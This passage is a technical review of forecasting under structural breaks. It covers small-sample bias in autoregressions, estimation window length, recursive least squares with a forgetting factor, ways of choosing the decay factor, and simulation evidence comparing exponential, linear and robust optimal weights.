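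The rest comes from the denominator. When φ is positive, errors that push the estimate up also tend to push later values further from the mean, which makes the denominator larger. Positive estimation errors are thus divided by larger numbers than negative ones. To the same order of approximation, this contributes −2φΣw_t². Adding the two gives

**bias of φ̂ ≈ −(1 + 3φ)Σw_t² = −(1 + 3φ) / effective sample size**

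With equal weights, this is the classical approximation −(1+3φ)/T. For φ = 0.9, it gives −0.37 at T = 10, −0.12 at T = 30 and −0.037 at T = 100. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated the same model and found −0.370, −0.135 and −0.039.

At φ = 0.9, exponential weights with γ = 0.95 have a bias of about −0.09, however long the series is. With 300 observations, the bias is about −0.012 for equal weights and −0.016 for linear weights. The −0.09 figure is the least certain of the three, because at φ = 0.9 a shock lasts long enough for the exponential weights to change noticeably.

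This bias lowers the estimate of φ, while false persistence raises it. After a shift in the mean, the two errors can offset each other by chance and leave the estimate close to the true φ. Giving observations from before the shift almost no weight removes the upward error but increases the downward one.

### Why the forecasts can still be unbiased

Forecasts can be unbiased even when the estimated coefficients are biased. Pesaran and Timmermann show this for series with breaks, extending an earlier result for stable autoregressions. If the errors have a symmetric distribution, the mean of the series does not change, and the average forecast error is finite, then that average is zero, even if the lag coefficients or the error variance change at a break.

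Reversing the sign of every error, past and future, moves every value of the series to the opposite side of the mean. The estimate of φ stays the same, because it depends only on squares and products of deviations, but the forecast error changes sign. The original and reversed errors are equally likely, so the forecast errors cancel on average. The same argument works for linear, exponential or any other fixed weights. It fails after a shift in the mean, because the shift doesn't change sign with the errors.

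The forecast is still biased for a given latest value. An estimate of φ that is too low predicts too fast a return to the mean, so the forecast is too low when the series is above its mean and too high when it is below. (One displayed inequality in the paper has the sign reversed, but the accompanying text is correct.) When φ = 0.9 and the latest value is one error standard deviation above the mean, the forecast is too low by an average of 0.37 standard deviations with ten observations and 0.04 with 100.

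Forecasts can also be inaccurate even if their average error is zero. When the lag coefficient changes, large positive and negative errors can cancel out.

### How much pre-break data to use

To measure these effects, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 50,000 series for each of nine cases. They assumed the forecaster knows the break date and uses equal weights within a window, then varied how many older observations the window includes. The table gives the MSFE divided by the current error variance for seven of these cases.

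| What changed | 10 new observations only | 10 new and 100 old | 30 new observations only | 30 new and 100 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (φ = 0.9) | 1.32 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| φ from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| φ from 0.6 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Mean from 1 to 2 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Mean from 2 to 1 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Error standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
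| Error standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

Ignoring the break raises the MSFE substantially only after the two large increases in persistence. Even then, a few old observations help when new data are scarce. When φ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, adding four to ten old observations to the ten new ones lowers the MSFE from 1.27 to 1.21. For a smaller rise, from 0.6 to 0.9, the best window generally includes 10 to 20 old observations.

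The shifts in the mean have almost no effect. Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that for breaks of this size, an expanding window, which uses all past data, is hard to beat. Self-correction accounts for much of this. The mean shifts by one error standard deviation, but at φ = 0.9 the series has a standard deviation of 2.3. With 100 old and ten new observations, the formula above gives an average miss of only 0.09, which adds less than 1% to the MSFE. A constant-only forecast would miss by 0.91. Even for a shift five times as large, the formula implies that using all the data raises the MSFE by roughly 13%, still less than the 32% or so from using ten observations alone. This estimate is rough because the formula is for large samples.

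When the noise has increased, the longest window is best, as it would be for estimating a mean. When the noise has decreased, including old data helps if there are ten new observations but hurts slightly if there are 30.

For lag coefficients, the direction of the change matters, whereas in the earlier formula for a mean only the squared size of the jump does. If φ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the old data raise the estimate, which offsets the downward small-sample bias. Adding five old observations to ten new ones reduces the bias from −0.226 to −0.036, and adding three old observations to 100 new ones reduces it from −0.028 to −0.003. If φ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the old data lower the estimate. They still help a little with ten new observations, where adding 30 old ones changes the bias from −0.39 to −0.27, but with 100 new observations they make the bias worse.

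The best window also depends on the latest value of the series. In the table, after the rise from 0.3 to 0.9, including 100 old observations makes forecasts worse on average. But if the latest value is only one error standard deviation above the mean, adding them to ten new observations lowers the MSFE from 1.81 to 1.27. Near the mean, the benefit of estimating the constant more precisely outweighs the harm of estimating the lag coefficient less accurately.

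In these results, long windows work better when few observations follow the break, when persistence has fallen or when the noise has increased. Shorter windows become better as new data accumulate, particularly after a large rise in persistence. Results for an AR(2) are broadly similar. A 2004 version of Pesaran and Timmermann's paper adds an application to macroeconomic series from the G7 countries and recommendations for choosing the window. Anatolyev and Kitov credit the version published in 2005 with writing the expanding window, the rolling window and exponential discounting as cases of one weighted estimator.

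### Several series tied together in the long run

*Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* (Nocciola, 2019) extends the analysis to error-correction models. These models describe series that individually have no fixed mean but share a stable long-run relationship. When the series deviate from that relationship, at least one of them adjusts, so the model uses the latest deviation to predict changes in the series.

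The simulations use two series, one a random walk and the other following it. In one experiment, a break raises the constant in their relationship from 2 to 3.5 and reduces the effect of the random walk from 0.5 to 0.1. With ten observations from after the break, adding a few from before it makes the forecasts worse. The error peaks at five old observations, where the two series' mean squared forecast errors sum to 7.9, of which unavoidable noise accounts for 2. Adding more old observations then reduces the error. A window with 20 is better than one with none, and the longest window, with 100, is best.

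With 100 post-break observations, the best window includes only three old ones, and the error is highest at 30. The pattern is similar in a second experiment, in which both the constant and the effect rise.

For these models, keeping some of the old data can therefore be worse than keeping all or none of it. Smooth weights may have the same problem, since they keep part of the old regime's influence. But Nocciola tested only windows, and each experiment fixed the latest values of the two series, so the peak could be elsewhere for other values.

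## How is the decay rate chosen, and how are the weights applied as new data arrive?

The calculations so far assumed a given decay factor γ and a single fit. A forecaster who updates a model every month has to refit it each time and choose γ from the same data. Refitting is easy because exponentially weighted least squares has an exact update that doesn't need the old observations. Choosing γ is much harder because a hundred observations can be too few to distinguish a half-life of six periods from equal weights.

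### Updating the fit one observation at a time

Engineers call the update recursive least squares with a forgetting factor, which is their name for γ. It stores only the latest coefficients, β̂_{t−1}, and a matrix P_{t−1}. When a new pair (x_t, y_t) arrives, the forecaster computes four lines, here in the order used in *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026):

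1. Gain: K_t = P_{t−1}x_t / (γ + x_t′P_{t−1}x_t)
2. Forecast error: e_t = y_t − x_t′β̂_{t−1}
3. Coefficients: β̂_t = β̂_{t−1} + K_te_t
4. Matrix: P_t = (P_{t−1} − K_tx_t′P_{t−1}) / γ

The gain is how far each coefficient moves per unit of forecast error. To see why the result equals a full refit, write A_t = Σγ^{t−s}x_sx_s′ and b_t = Σγ^{t−s}x_sy_s, so that the exponentially weighted estimate is A_t⁻¹b_t. A new observation shrinks every old weight by the same factor, which gives

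A_t = γA_{t−1} + x_tx_t′ and b_t = γb_{t−1} + x_ty_t

Now replace b_{t−1} with A_{t−1}β̂_{t−1}, and γA_{t−1} with A_t − x_tx_t′. The second equation becomes b_t = A_tβ̂_{t−1} + x_te_t, and multiplying by A_t⁻¹ gives

β̂_t = β̂_{t−1} + A_t⁻¹x_te_t

The matrix P_t is A_t⁻¹. Line 4 is the standard formula for updating an inverse after adding x_tx_t′, and A_t⁻¹x_t works out to K_t.

We can check this with the seven-number series from the first section. With γ = 0.5, the first five observations give an estimate of 0.563 and P = 1/33.24 = 0.0301. The sixth observation has x = 1.62 and y = 1.458, so the gain is 0.084 and the forecast error is 0.546. The new estimate is 0.563 + 0.084 × 0.546 = 0.609, which matches the full calculation.

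The recursion needs a starting guess β̂₀ and a matrix P₀. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) show in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* that these starting values add a penalty, γ^t(β − β̂₀)′P₀⁻¹(β − β̂₀), to the sum of squares. After 100 observations, the penalty has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size at γ = 0.95, but only to 37% at γ = 0.99, so a poor guess can affect the estimates for years. Fitting the first few dozen observations in the usual way and starting the recursion from there avoids the problem.

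### Constant gain, and linear weights

Economists know the same method as constant-gain least squares. Dividing A_t by the sum of the weights gives R_t, the weighted average of x_sx_s′, and the update becomes

β̂_t = β̂_{t−1} + g_tR_t⁻¹x_te_t, with R_t = R_{t−1} + g_t(x_tx_t′ − R_{t−1})

Here g_t is a single number, the newest observation's share of the total weight. With exponential weights it settles at 1 − γ, so a constant gain of 0.05 means γ = 0.95. In *A Simple Recursive Forecasting Model*, Branch and Evans took the method from the literature on how people learn to form expectations and used it for forecasting. *Forecasting inflation using constant gain least squares* applies it to autoregressions for inflation in four countries and favours a gain of 0.05.

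The other schemes differ only in the factor that multiplies the old sums:

| Scheme | Factor on the old sums at step t | Newest observation's share, g_t |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1/t |
| Linear | (t−1)/t | 2/(t+1) |
| Exponential | γ | (1−γ)/(1−γ^t), approaching 1−γ |

Linear weights on the full sample can therefore use the same four lines, with (t−1)/t in place of γ. The update takes as little computation, but its forgetting factor changes every period and approaches 1. In a long sample, the newest observation gets about twice the share of the total weight that it would get under equal weights, and both shares shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

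Linear weights inside a rolling window have no such shortcut. Each new observation lowers all the old weights by the same amount, not the same proportion, so no single factor can update the sums. The forecaster has to subtract the window's unweighted sums from its weighted ones and remove the oldest observation from the unweighted sums. This requires storing the last R observations, which is trivial for a monthly series but matters more for a sensor that produces thousands of readings per second.

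### When recent data carry little information

Forgetting old data is risky if the new data do not replace the lost information. If the predictors are zero for i periods, A_t shrinks by a factor of γ each period and its inverse grows to γ^{−i} times its earlier size, as the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) points out. Engineers call this growth windup. After 100 such periods, the inverse is about 170 times as large at γ = 0.95 and 38,000 times as large at γ = 0.90, while at γ = 1 it does not grow.

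The predictors in an autoregression are rarely zero, but they can stop varying, as when a central bank holds an interest rate at one level for seven years. During that time, monthly data determine only the forecast at that level, c + φ times the rate, and not φ itself. At γ = 0.95, the information about φ from before the hold shrinks by a factor of 74. When the rate changes again, the gain is so large that one or two observations can move the estimate of φ far from its previous value.

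Forecasts can be accurate even when the estimated coefficients are wrong. Goel and colleagues prove that without noise the forecast errors converge to zero whether or not the predictors vary enough to identify the coefficients. In one of their examples with a constant input, the coefficients converge to the wrong values. Most economic series are less exposed to this problem, because an autoregression's own errors keep its predictors varying.

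One remedy, used in *Passive Identification*, is to skip the update when the new predictors carry too little information, so that γ discounts by the number of accepted observations instead of by time. Goel and colleagues discount old data only in the directions where new information arrives. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) updates a QR factorisation, which makes solving least squares less sensitive to rounding but cannot restore information that the weights have discarded. *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (2025) notes that a penalty on the coefficients keeps the matrix well conditioned but may bias the estimates. According to *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), such remedies also make P_t a less reliable guide to the uncertainty of the coefficients.

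### Choosing γ by convention

The simplest choice is a customary value, but customs differ widely:

| Source of the convention | Decay factor | Half-life in periods | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, for discounted least squares | 0.70 to 0.95 | 1.9 to 13.5 | 6 to 39 |
| *Adaptive Control* | 0.95 to 0.99 | 13.5 to 69 | 39 to 199 |
| Goel and colleagues | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 69 to 6,931 | 199 to 19,999 |

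Brown's range comes from *Forecasting Sleep Apnea with Dynamic Network Models* (2013), which found that slightly faster forgetting worked best for its own data. Much of the spread probably reflects how often people sample. A decay factor applies per observation, so a factor of 0.98 for monthly data forgets at the same speed in calendar time as 0.98³, or about 0.94, for quarterly data. A half-life in months or years is easier to reason about and can be converted to a decay factor. Goel and colleagues add that performance is often extremely sensitive to the factor and that engineers typically find it by trial and error.

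### Estimating γ from the data

A forecaster can instead test many values of γ on past data, making a one-step forecast at every past date from earlier data only, and pick the value with the lowest average squared error. In-sample errors can't be used to choose γ, because a small enough γ puts nearly all the weight on as many observations as there are coefficients, and the model fits these almost perfectly however badly it forecasts.

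*Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation* (2026) adjusts the speed of adaptation after each observation, in the direction that would have made that observation more likely. A single observation gives a very noisy estimate of this direction, so the method averages the adjustments over time, which introduces a second forgetting factor.

Another approach is to estimate how fast the coefficients drift relative to the noise and convert that ratio into γ. For a drifting mean, the conversion is the formula derived earlier. Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently than estimating the ratio from the correlation between neighbouring changes in the series, which equals −γ/(1+γ²). The correlation gives a poor estimate because it is −0.499 at γ = 0.95 and −0.488 at γ = 0.80, a difference much smaller than its standard error of about 0.07 with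 100 observations.

For a regression, the corresponding tool is the Kalman filter, a recursive estimator for coefficients that follow random walks. The filter adds a matrix of drift variances to the matrix that recursive least squares divides by γ, so uncertainty about a coefficient that the data do not inform grows linearly instead of geometrically. El Yaagoubi Bourakna, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Smooth Online Parameter Estimation for time varying VAR models*, caution that the filter is optimal only if the forecaster knows these variances, and in practice they too need estimating.

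### The rule of Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price

Giraitis and colleagues supply a theory for tuning on past errors. Their forecast is a weighted average of past values in which an observation j periods back has a weight proportional to K(j/H). The function K sets the shape of the weights and H sets the length of the memory. Exponential weights have K(u) = e^{−u}, so that γ = e^{−1/H}. A rolling window is another case, and so are linear weights within a rolling window. The rule picks the H that minimises

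Q(H) = (1/(T − T₀ + 1)) Σ (y_t − ŷ_{t|t−1}(H))², summed from t = T₀ to T

where ŷ_{t|t−1}(H) is the forecast of y_t from earlier data. In the theory, T₀ becomes a negligible fraction of the sample as T grows, so the average covers nearly all past errors, not only recent ones. H must also stay below T₀, which excludes linear weights on the full sample.

The model is y_t = β_t + u_t, where the noise u_t is stationary, has short memory and is independent of the level β_t. The level can be constant, follow a trend or a random walk, or jump once near the end of the sample, and the forecaster needn't know which. Giraitis and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, the MSFE with the tuned H approaches the MSFE with the best fixed H. The minimised value of Q also estimates that MSFE.

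The rule reacts slowly to a jump. The number of new observations required grows in proportion to √T, and for a rolling window it is about √(3T) divided by the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. In a sample of 200, this is about 24 observations for a jump of one standard deviation and 49 for a jump of half that size. A much more recent jump doesn't affect the choice of H, and it raises the MSFE by the full square of its size.

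A low tuned γ is not evidence that the level has changed, since it may instead be compensating for a lag missing from the model. If the noise is an AR(1) with a coefficient above 1/3, exponential weights with a short memory give better forecasts than the full-sample mean even when the level is constant, because recent values help to predict the next one.

These results apply to the weights in an average, not to those used to estimate an autoregression. Giraitis and colleagues combine an autoregression with a weighted average either by fitting an AR(1) and applying the weighted average to its residuals, or by choosing the AR coefficient φ and H together. In both cases, the discounting applies to the level.

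The 2026 R package forecastADAPT, which Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, in *Adaptive forecasting*, describe, reverses the order. Its function forAD works as follows:

1. At each date it chooses the decay factor between 0.001 and 1 that minimises the average squared error of the latest 50 one-step forecasts.
2. It forecasts the series with the resulting exponentially weighted average.
3. It fits autoregressions with one to three lags to the errors of these forecasts, with equal weights on up to 400 recent errors, and adds the predicted error to the forecast.
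4. It can repeat the exponential smoothing on the errors before step 3, in case one pass leaves some of a break behind.

It then compares all versions by their MSFE over the latest 100 forecasts. In a simulated example with a slowly moving mean and negatively correlated noise, adding one lag in step 3 lowered the MSFE from 0.39 to 0.29.

Dalla and colleagues present the 50-error window as an application of the 2013 theory. However, the proofs cover an average over nearly the whole sample, and the 2013 paper discusses tuning on a recent subsample only as an extension. A short window lets γ adjust sooner after a break but makes it noisier.

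### The cost of an estimated decay factor

For a drifting mean, the standard error of the estimated γ in large samples is about √((1−γ²)/n), where n is the number of forecast errors. If the true value is 0.95, the standard error is 0.03 with 100 errors and 0.04 with 50. A range of two standard errors either side of 0.95 therefore runs from 0.89 to above 1 with 100 errors, and from 0.86 to above 1 with 50. The formula is rough this close to 1, but it shows that samples of this size give only an imprecise estimate of γ.

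Giraitis and colleagues' simulations show what this can cost. They forecast observations 101 to 200 of series with independent noise and a constant mean. Tuned exponential weights raised the MSFE by 8.5% relative to the full-sample mean, while a fixed factor of 0.99 raised it by 0.3%. By the formula for estimation variance, the first figure is what a fixed γ of about 0.83 would cost. It is also about as large as the 8% that weighting with γ = 0.95 gained in the earlier example of a recent jump of half a standard deviation. (The scores for fixed weights seem to belong to faster decay than their labels. The entry for 0.5 almost equals the one for using the last observation alone, and the whole column fits decay factors of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the printed value. "0.99" is then really 0.98.)

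The loss from tuning the weights was far smaller in McCarthy and Jensen's study, about 0.1%, but their series had 500 observations. The sampling error also affects inference. Mayer (2022), in *Two-step estimation in linear regressions with adaptive learning*, proves that when the gain is estimated in a first step, the error in that estimate generally affects the estimated regression coefficients. Standard errors that treat the gain as known will therefore usually be wrong.

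One way to limit the damage from a poorly chosen γ is to avoid relying on a single value. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model that carries uncertainty about γ into the forecast. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, run 16 recursions in parallel, 15 with γ from 0.95 to 0.9998 and one with γ = 1, and combine their forecasts according to past performance.

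Their theory explains why a coarse grid is enough. Write h for 1/(1−γ), k for the number of coefficients and M for the total distance that the best coefficients travel over T periods. Then the extra squared error of one recursion, added up over all periods, is at most about

C₁kT/h + C₂hM

for constants C₁ and C₂. The best h is proportional to √(kT/M), which the forecaster doesn't know, but being wrong by a factor of two raises the sum by only 25%. Spacing the values of h by a constant ratio therefore puts one of them close enough. Combining N forecasts adds a total cost proportional to √(NT), which becomes negligible per period as T grows. The proof requires bounded data and bounded coefficient estimates.

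### Averaging over estimation windows

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, avoid γ altogether. They estimate the same model on windows of many lengths, all ending at the latest observation, and give the forecasts equal weight. For a mean, this is equivalent to a single set of observation weights. Let the windows run from R_min to T observations, which makes m = T − R_min + 1 windows. The a-th most recent observation belongs to every window of length a or more and has a weight of 1/R in a window of length R. Its overall weight is therefore

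(1/m) Σ 1/R, summed from R = max(a, R_min) to T

Setting R_min = 1 gives almost exactly the robust optimal weights. A larger R_min gives the latest R_min observations equal weight, because they belong to every window. With T = 100 and R_min = 10, each of the ten newest observations gets a weight of 0.026, the fiftieth newest gets 0.008 and the oldest gets 0.0001. The effective sample size is 60.

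Ten observations after a jump of one standard deviation, the relative MSFE is 0.86. Exponential weights give 0.76 at γ = 0.95 and 0.95 at γ = 0.99, so window averaging falls in between. If nothing has changed, it costs 0.7%. Pesaran and Pick conclude from similar calculations that the choice of γ largely decides whether exponential weighting or window averaging does better. (Their figures flatter exponential weights slightly, because the bias formula counts one post-break observation too many.)

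In an autoregression the equivalence is only approximate, because each window produces its own lag coefficients, and averaging the resulting forecasts is not the same as fitting one model with the averaged weights. The minimum window length also matters more. Ten observations may be enough to estimate a mean, but an AR(4) fitted to ten observations has five coefficients and can produce erratic forecasts, which enter the average with the same weight as the others.

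### Adding a penalty

Heavy discounting leaves few effective observations per coefficient, and a penalty on large coefficients can offset some of the resulting noise. Luxenberg and Boyd minimise the exponentially weighted loss plus any convex penalty. Ridge regression, the most common version, penalises the sum of squared coefficients, and its solution for weights that sum to one is

β̂ = (Σw_tx_tx_t′ + κI)⁻¹ Σw_tx_ty_t

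where κ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. In an autoregression it makes sense to leave the constant out of the penalty by setting its entry in I to zero. Otherwise the penalty pulls the forecasts towards zero even if the series has a mean of 50.

The forecaster still needs to store only the two weighted sums, but must solve the equations again each period. The four-line recursion cannot be used because the penalty implied by its starting values fades, while κ stays constant. The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and can set some of them to exactly zero, uses the same stored sums. With a loss other than squared error, such as one less sensitive to outliers, an exact fit generally requires the whole history. In that case, Luxenberg and Boyd keep a window of recent data and approximate the loss on older data by a quadratic function.

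For an AR(1) without a constant, ridge multiplies the estimate of φ by a factor below 1. If φ = 0.3 and the effective sample size is 39, the best factor is about 0.79, which lowers the mean squared forecast error due to estimating φ from 2.6% of the error variance to 2.0%. At φ = 0.9 the best factor is 0.99 and the gain is negligible. Too strong a penalty would harm forecasts there, since the estimate is already too low on average in small samples.

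A penalty can also pull the coefficients towards values other than zero. El Yaagoubi Bourakna and colleagues pull them towards the previous period's coefficients, assuming that the true ones change smoothly. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2026) adds a parameter α, between 0 and 1, alongside the decay factor. For a stationary series, the estimated mean is α times the exponentially weighted average plus (1 − α) times the long-run mean. If the full-sample average is used as the long-run mean, the observation weights are partly exponential and partly equal, like those that Jeong and colleagues derived for temporary shifts. Each of these methods adds a setting, such as κ or α, that the forecaster must also choose from limited data.

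### Testing a scheme without using future data

A fair test repeats the forecaster's situation at each past date:

1. Divide the series, in order, into a stretch for the first fit, a stretch for tuning and a stretch for the final test. List the candidates in advance, including equal weights with the same lags.
2. At each date in the tuning stretch, fit every candidate to the data available then, forecast the next value and record the error once the outcome is known. Choosing lags, removing outliers, rescaling and dating breaks all belong inside this loop. If statistical agencies revise the series, use the figures published at the time.
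3. Choose γ, the penalty and any minimum window by their MSFE in the tuning stretch. A rule that retunes γ every period is a candidate in its own right, and at each date it may use only errors already known. For forecasts h periods ahead, these are errors from forecasts made at least h periods earlier.
4. Run the chosen scheme and equal weights through the test stretch once. Report the relative MSFE and the standard error of the average difference in squared errors, and plot the running total of the differences to see whether one episode produced the whole gain.

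Wang and colleagues follow this pattern in forecasting French electricity demand. They trained the underlying models on data from 2012 to 2018, chose the remaining settings without using the test period, and then forecast 746 days from January 2019, updating only after each day's outcome was known. They disclose that they used actual temperatures, which an operational forecaster would not have had, instead of temperature forecasts.

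Step 4 allows only one run because the lowest of several noisy MSFEs tends to understate the winner's future error, and forecastADAPT compares eight versions by default. Even a single comparison is imprecise. If two forecasts typically differ by a fifth of the error's standard deviation, the difference in their squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.4 times the error variance. Over 100 forecasts, the average difference then has a standard error of about 4% of the error variance, so reliably detecting a true improvement of 2% would take well over a thousand forecasts.

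## How much has weighting improved forecasts in simulations and on real data?

On real data, mild discounting has usually raised or lowered the MSFE by about 10% or less. It helped most where breaks were common. The large losses came mainly from choosing the decay factor based on too few forecasts, or from discounting heavily in a model with many coefficients.

### A drifting mean

Pesaran and colleagues simulated 10,000 series for each of several sample lengths and speeds of drift. The mean of each series followed a random walk, and they used each method to forecast the next value. For exponential weights, they estimated γ by fitting a first-order moving average to the changes in the series. The table shows some of the relative MSFEs. They did not test linear weights, so the last column comes from the earlier formula for a drifting mean.

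| T | True γ | Best weights, γ known | Exponential, γ estimated | Robust optimal | Linear (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.643 | 0.702 | 0.738 | 0.829 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.990 | 1.037 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.016 | 1.019 | 1.004 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.530 | 0.696 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.942 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.984 | 1.002 | 0.985 | 0.991 |

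With fast drift and 200 observations, exponential weights lower the MSFE by 71%, and having to estimate γ barely reduces the gain. With slow drift and 50 observations, they lower it by only 1% even when γ is known, and raise it by nearly 4% when γ is estimated.

The *Web supplement to Pesaran, Pick, Pranovich (2012)* reports that when the true γ is 0.95, these estimates are typically off by about 0.09 with 50 observations and 0.03 with 200. An error of 0.09 can reduce the estimated half-life from 14 periods to less than five. Linear weights require no estimation, and in the second row they do about as well as the best weights, but they do much worse when the drift is fast.

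### A jump in the mean

In a second experiment, the mean jumped once. The next table is for 100 observations, ten of them after the jump. The last two rows again come from a formula, this time for a single jump.

| Method | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, known break | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Optimal weights, estimated break | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Post-break data only, estimated break | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
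| Robust optimal | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Robust optimal, break between 75% and 98% of the sample | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |
| Exponential, estimated γ | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.337 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 (formula) | 0.919 | 0.759 | 0.576 |
| Linear (formula) | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.857 |

Estimating the break gives slightly worse forecasts than ignoring it when the jump is half a standard deviation. For a jump of two standard deviations, forecasts based on the estimated break are almost as good as those based on the true one. Robust optimal weights need no estimated date and are safer after small jumps, but they give old data too much weight after large ones.

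The results for estimating γ follow a similar pattern. An estimated γ does worse than a fixed γ of 0.95 after the two smaller jumps but much better after the largest. A large jump makes the series look as if it drifts quickly, which lowers the estimate of γ and so discounts older observations faster.

The supplement also reports the experiment with errors half as variable before the jump as after it, and concludes that the change in variance hardly matters. That is true of robust optimal weights but not of exponential weights with an estimated γ. With 100 observations, five of them after a jump of two standard deviations, the change in variance lowers the relative MSFE of these exponential weights from 0.666 to 0.469, probably because the jump stands out more when the earlier data are less variable, so the estimate of γ falls further.

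### A jump in a regression slope

The third experiment used one outside predictor, drawn independently each period, whose slope changed once. For this model Pesaran and colleagues used constant-gain least squares, in which γ is one minus the gain. They tested gains from 0.01 to 0.99 on the last 25 observations of each sample and kept the best. The table shows results for samples in which the slope changed after 95% of the observations.

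| T | Method | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Constant gain, tuned | 1.306 | 1.144 | 0.985 |
| 50 | Robust optimal | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.836 |
| 100 | Constant gain, tuned | 1.118 | 0.999 | 0.774 |
| 100 | Robust optimal | 0.979 | 0.929 | 0.854 |
| 200 | Constant gain, tuned | 1.017 | 0.892 | 0.559 |
| 200 | Robust optimal | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.842 |

The 31% loss in the first row is far larger than exponential weighting alone should cause. The large-sample MSFE formula gives a score of about 0.98 there for a fixed γ of 0.95. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from tuning on 25 errors, which can easily favour a very high gain by chance.

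The update formula may have added to it. The exact update from the previous section divides the step by R_t, which already includes the newest observation, so one observation can pull the fitted value towards its own outcome but never past it. Pesaran and colleagues print the formula with R_{t−1} instead. If their programs use this version, an unusually large predictor value can make the coefficients overshoot, and a high gain makes this more likely.

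### An autoregression after one break

None of these models has lags, but the supplement adds a small experiment with an AR(1). Its lag coefficient starts at 0.1 and its constant at 0. At the break, the lag coefficient rises to 0.6, the constant rises to 1, or both change. These relative MSFEs are for 100 observations, ten of them after the break.

| What changed | Robust optimal | Window averaging | Optimal weights, estimated break | Post-break data, estimated break |
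|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag coefficient | 0.882 | 0.920 | 1.104 | 1.190 |
| Constant | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.902 |
| Both | 0.504 | 0.629 | 0.445 | 0.494 |

Optimal weights with an estimated break did worse than equal weights in all six cases where only the lag coefficient changed, while robust optimal weights beat equal weights in every case. The main paper's claim that both bring substantial improvements in dynamic models is therefore too favourable to optimal weights when the break is estimated.

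The starting coefficient of 0.1 limits how far the results apply to more persistent series. After a shift in the mean, more of the forecast error corrects itself when a series is more persistent, so weighting would improve the forecasts less. To save computation, the supplement also leaves out constant-gain least squares.

In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) tested exponentially weighted AR(1)s on simulated series of 150 observations with a break at observation 110. They averaged the errors of forecasts made from observation 100 onwards. One version used γ = 0.95, and another averaged three forecasts, with γ of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They report ratios of root mean squared errors. The table shows the squares of these ratios, which are relative MSFEs.

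| Change in the AR(1) | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Exponential, γ = 0.7 to 0.9 | Window averaging | Rolling window, R = 20 | Rolling window, R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (φ = 0.2) | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| φ from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| φ from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Constant from 0 to 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
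| Constant from 0 to 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Discounting helps much more after a rise in persistence than after an equally large fall, as the large-sample theory predicts. But it harms forecasts of a stable series more than the theory suggests. At γ = 0.95, the approximation for an AR(1) gives a loss of 3% to 4%, while the simulated loss is about 8%. The approximation is less accurate when the effective sample is small.

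Eklund and colleagues also tried waiting for evidence of a break. Every period they ran a test designed for repeated use, and once it detected a change they moved gradually to post-break data. This almost never made forecasts worse, but it improved them only a little. When φ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the faster of two versions lowered the MSFE by only 4%, compared with 33% for exponential weights at γ = 0.95. Detecting a break takes time, and the forecaster then still has to wait for enough new data.

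### Breaks that keep happening

The best decay factor depends heavily on whether the model has lags. Eklund and colleagues simulated 300 observations of a series with no lags whose mean jumped at random, on average every ten periods. When each jump was between −1 and 1, the fast-decaying schemes, with γ of 0.7 to 0.9, had a relative MSFE of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for γ = 0.95 and 0.36 for window averaging. Their working paper, *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010), derives a similar ranking for means that jump at random, with exponential weights first, rolling windows second and window averaging third.

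The fast schemes did badly in an AR(1). When the lag coefficient changed every ten periods on average, to a new value between −0.8 and 0.8, their relative MSFE was 1.04, compared with 0.85 for γ = 0.95 and 0.90 for window averaging. When the new values were only between −0.2 and 0.2, the fast schemes' relative MSFE was 1.56.

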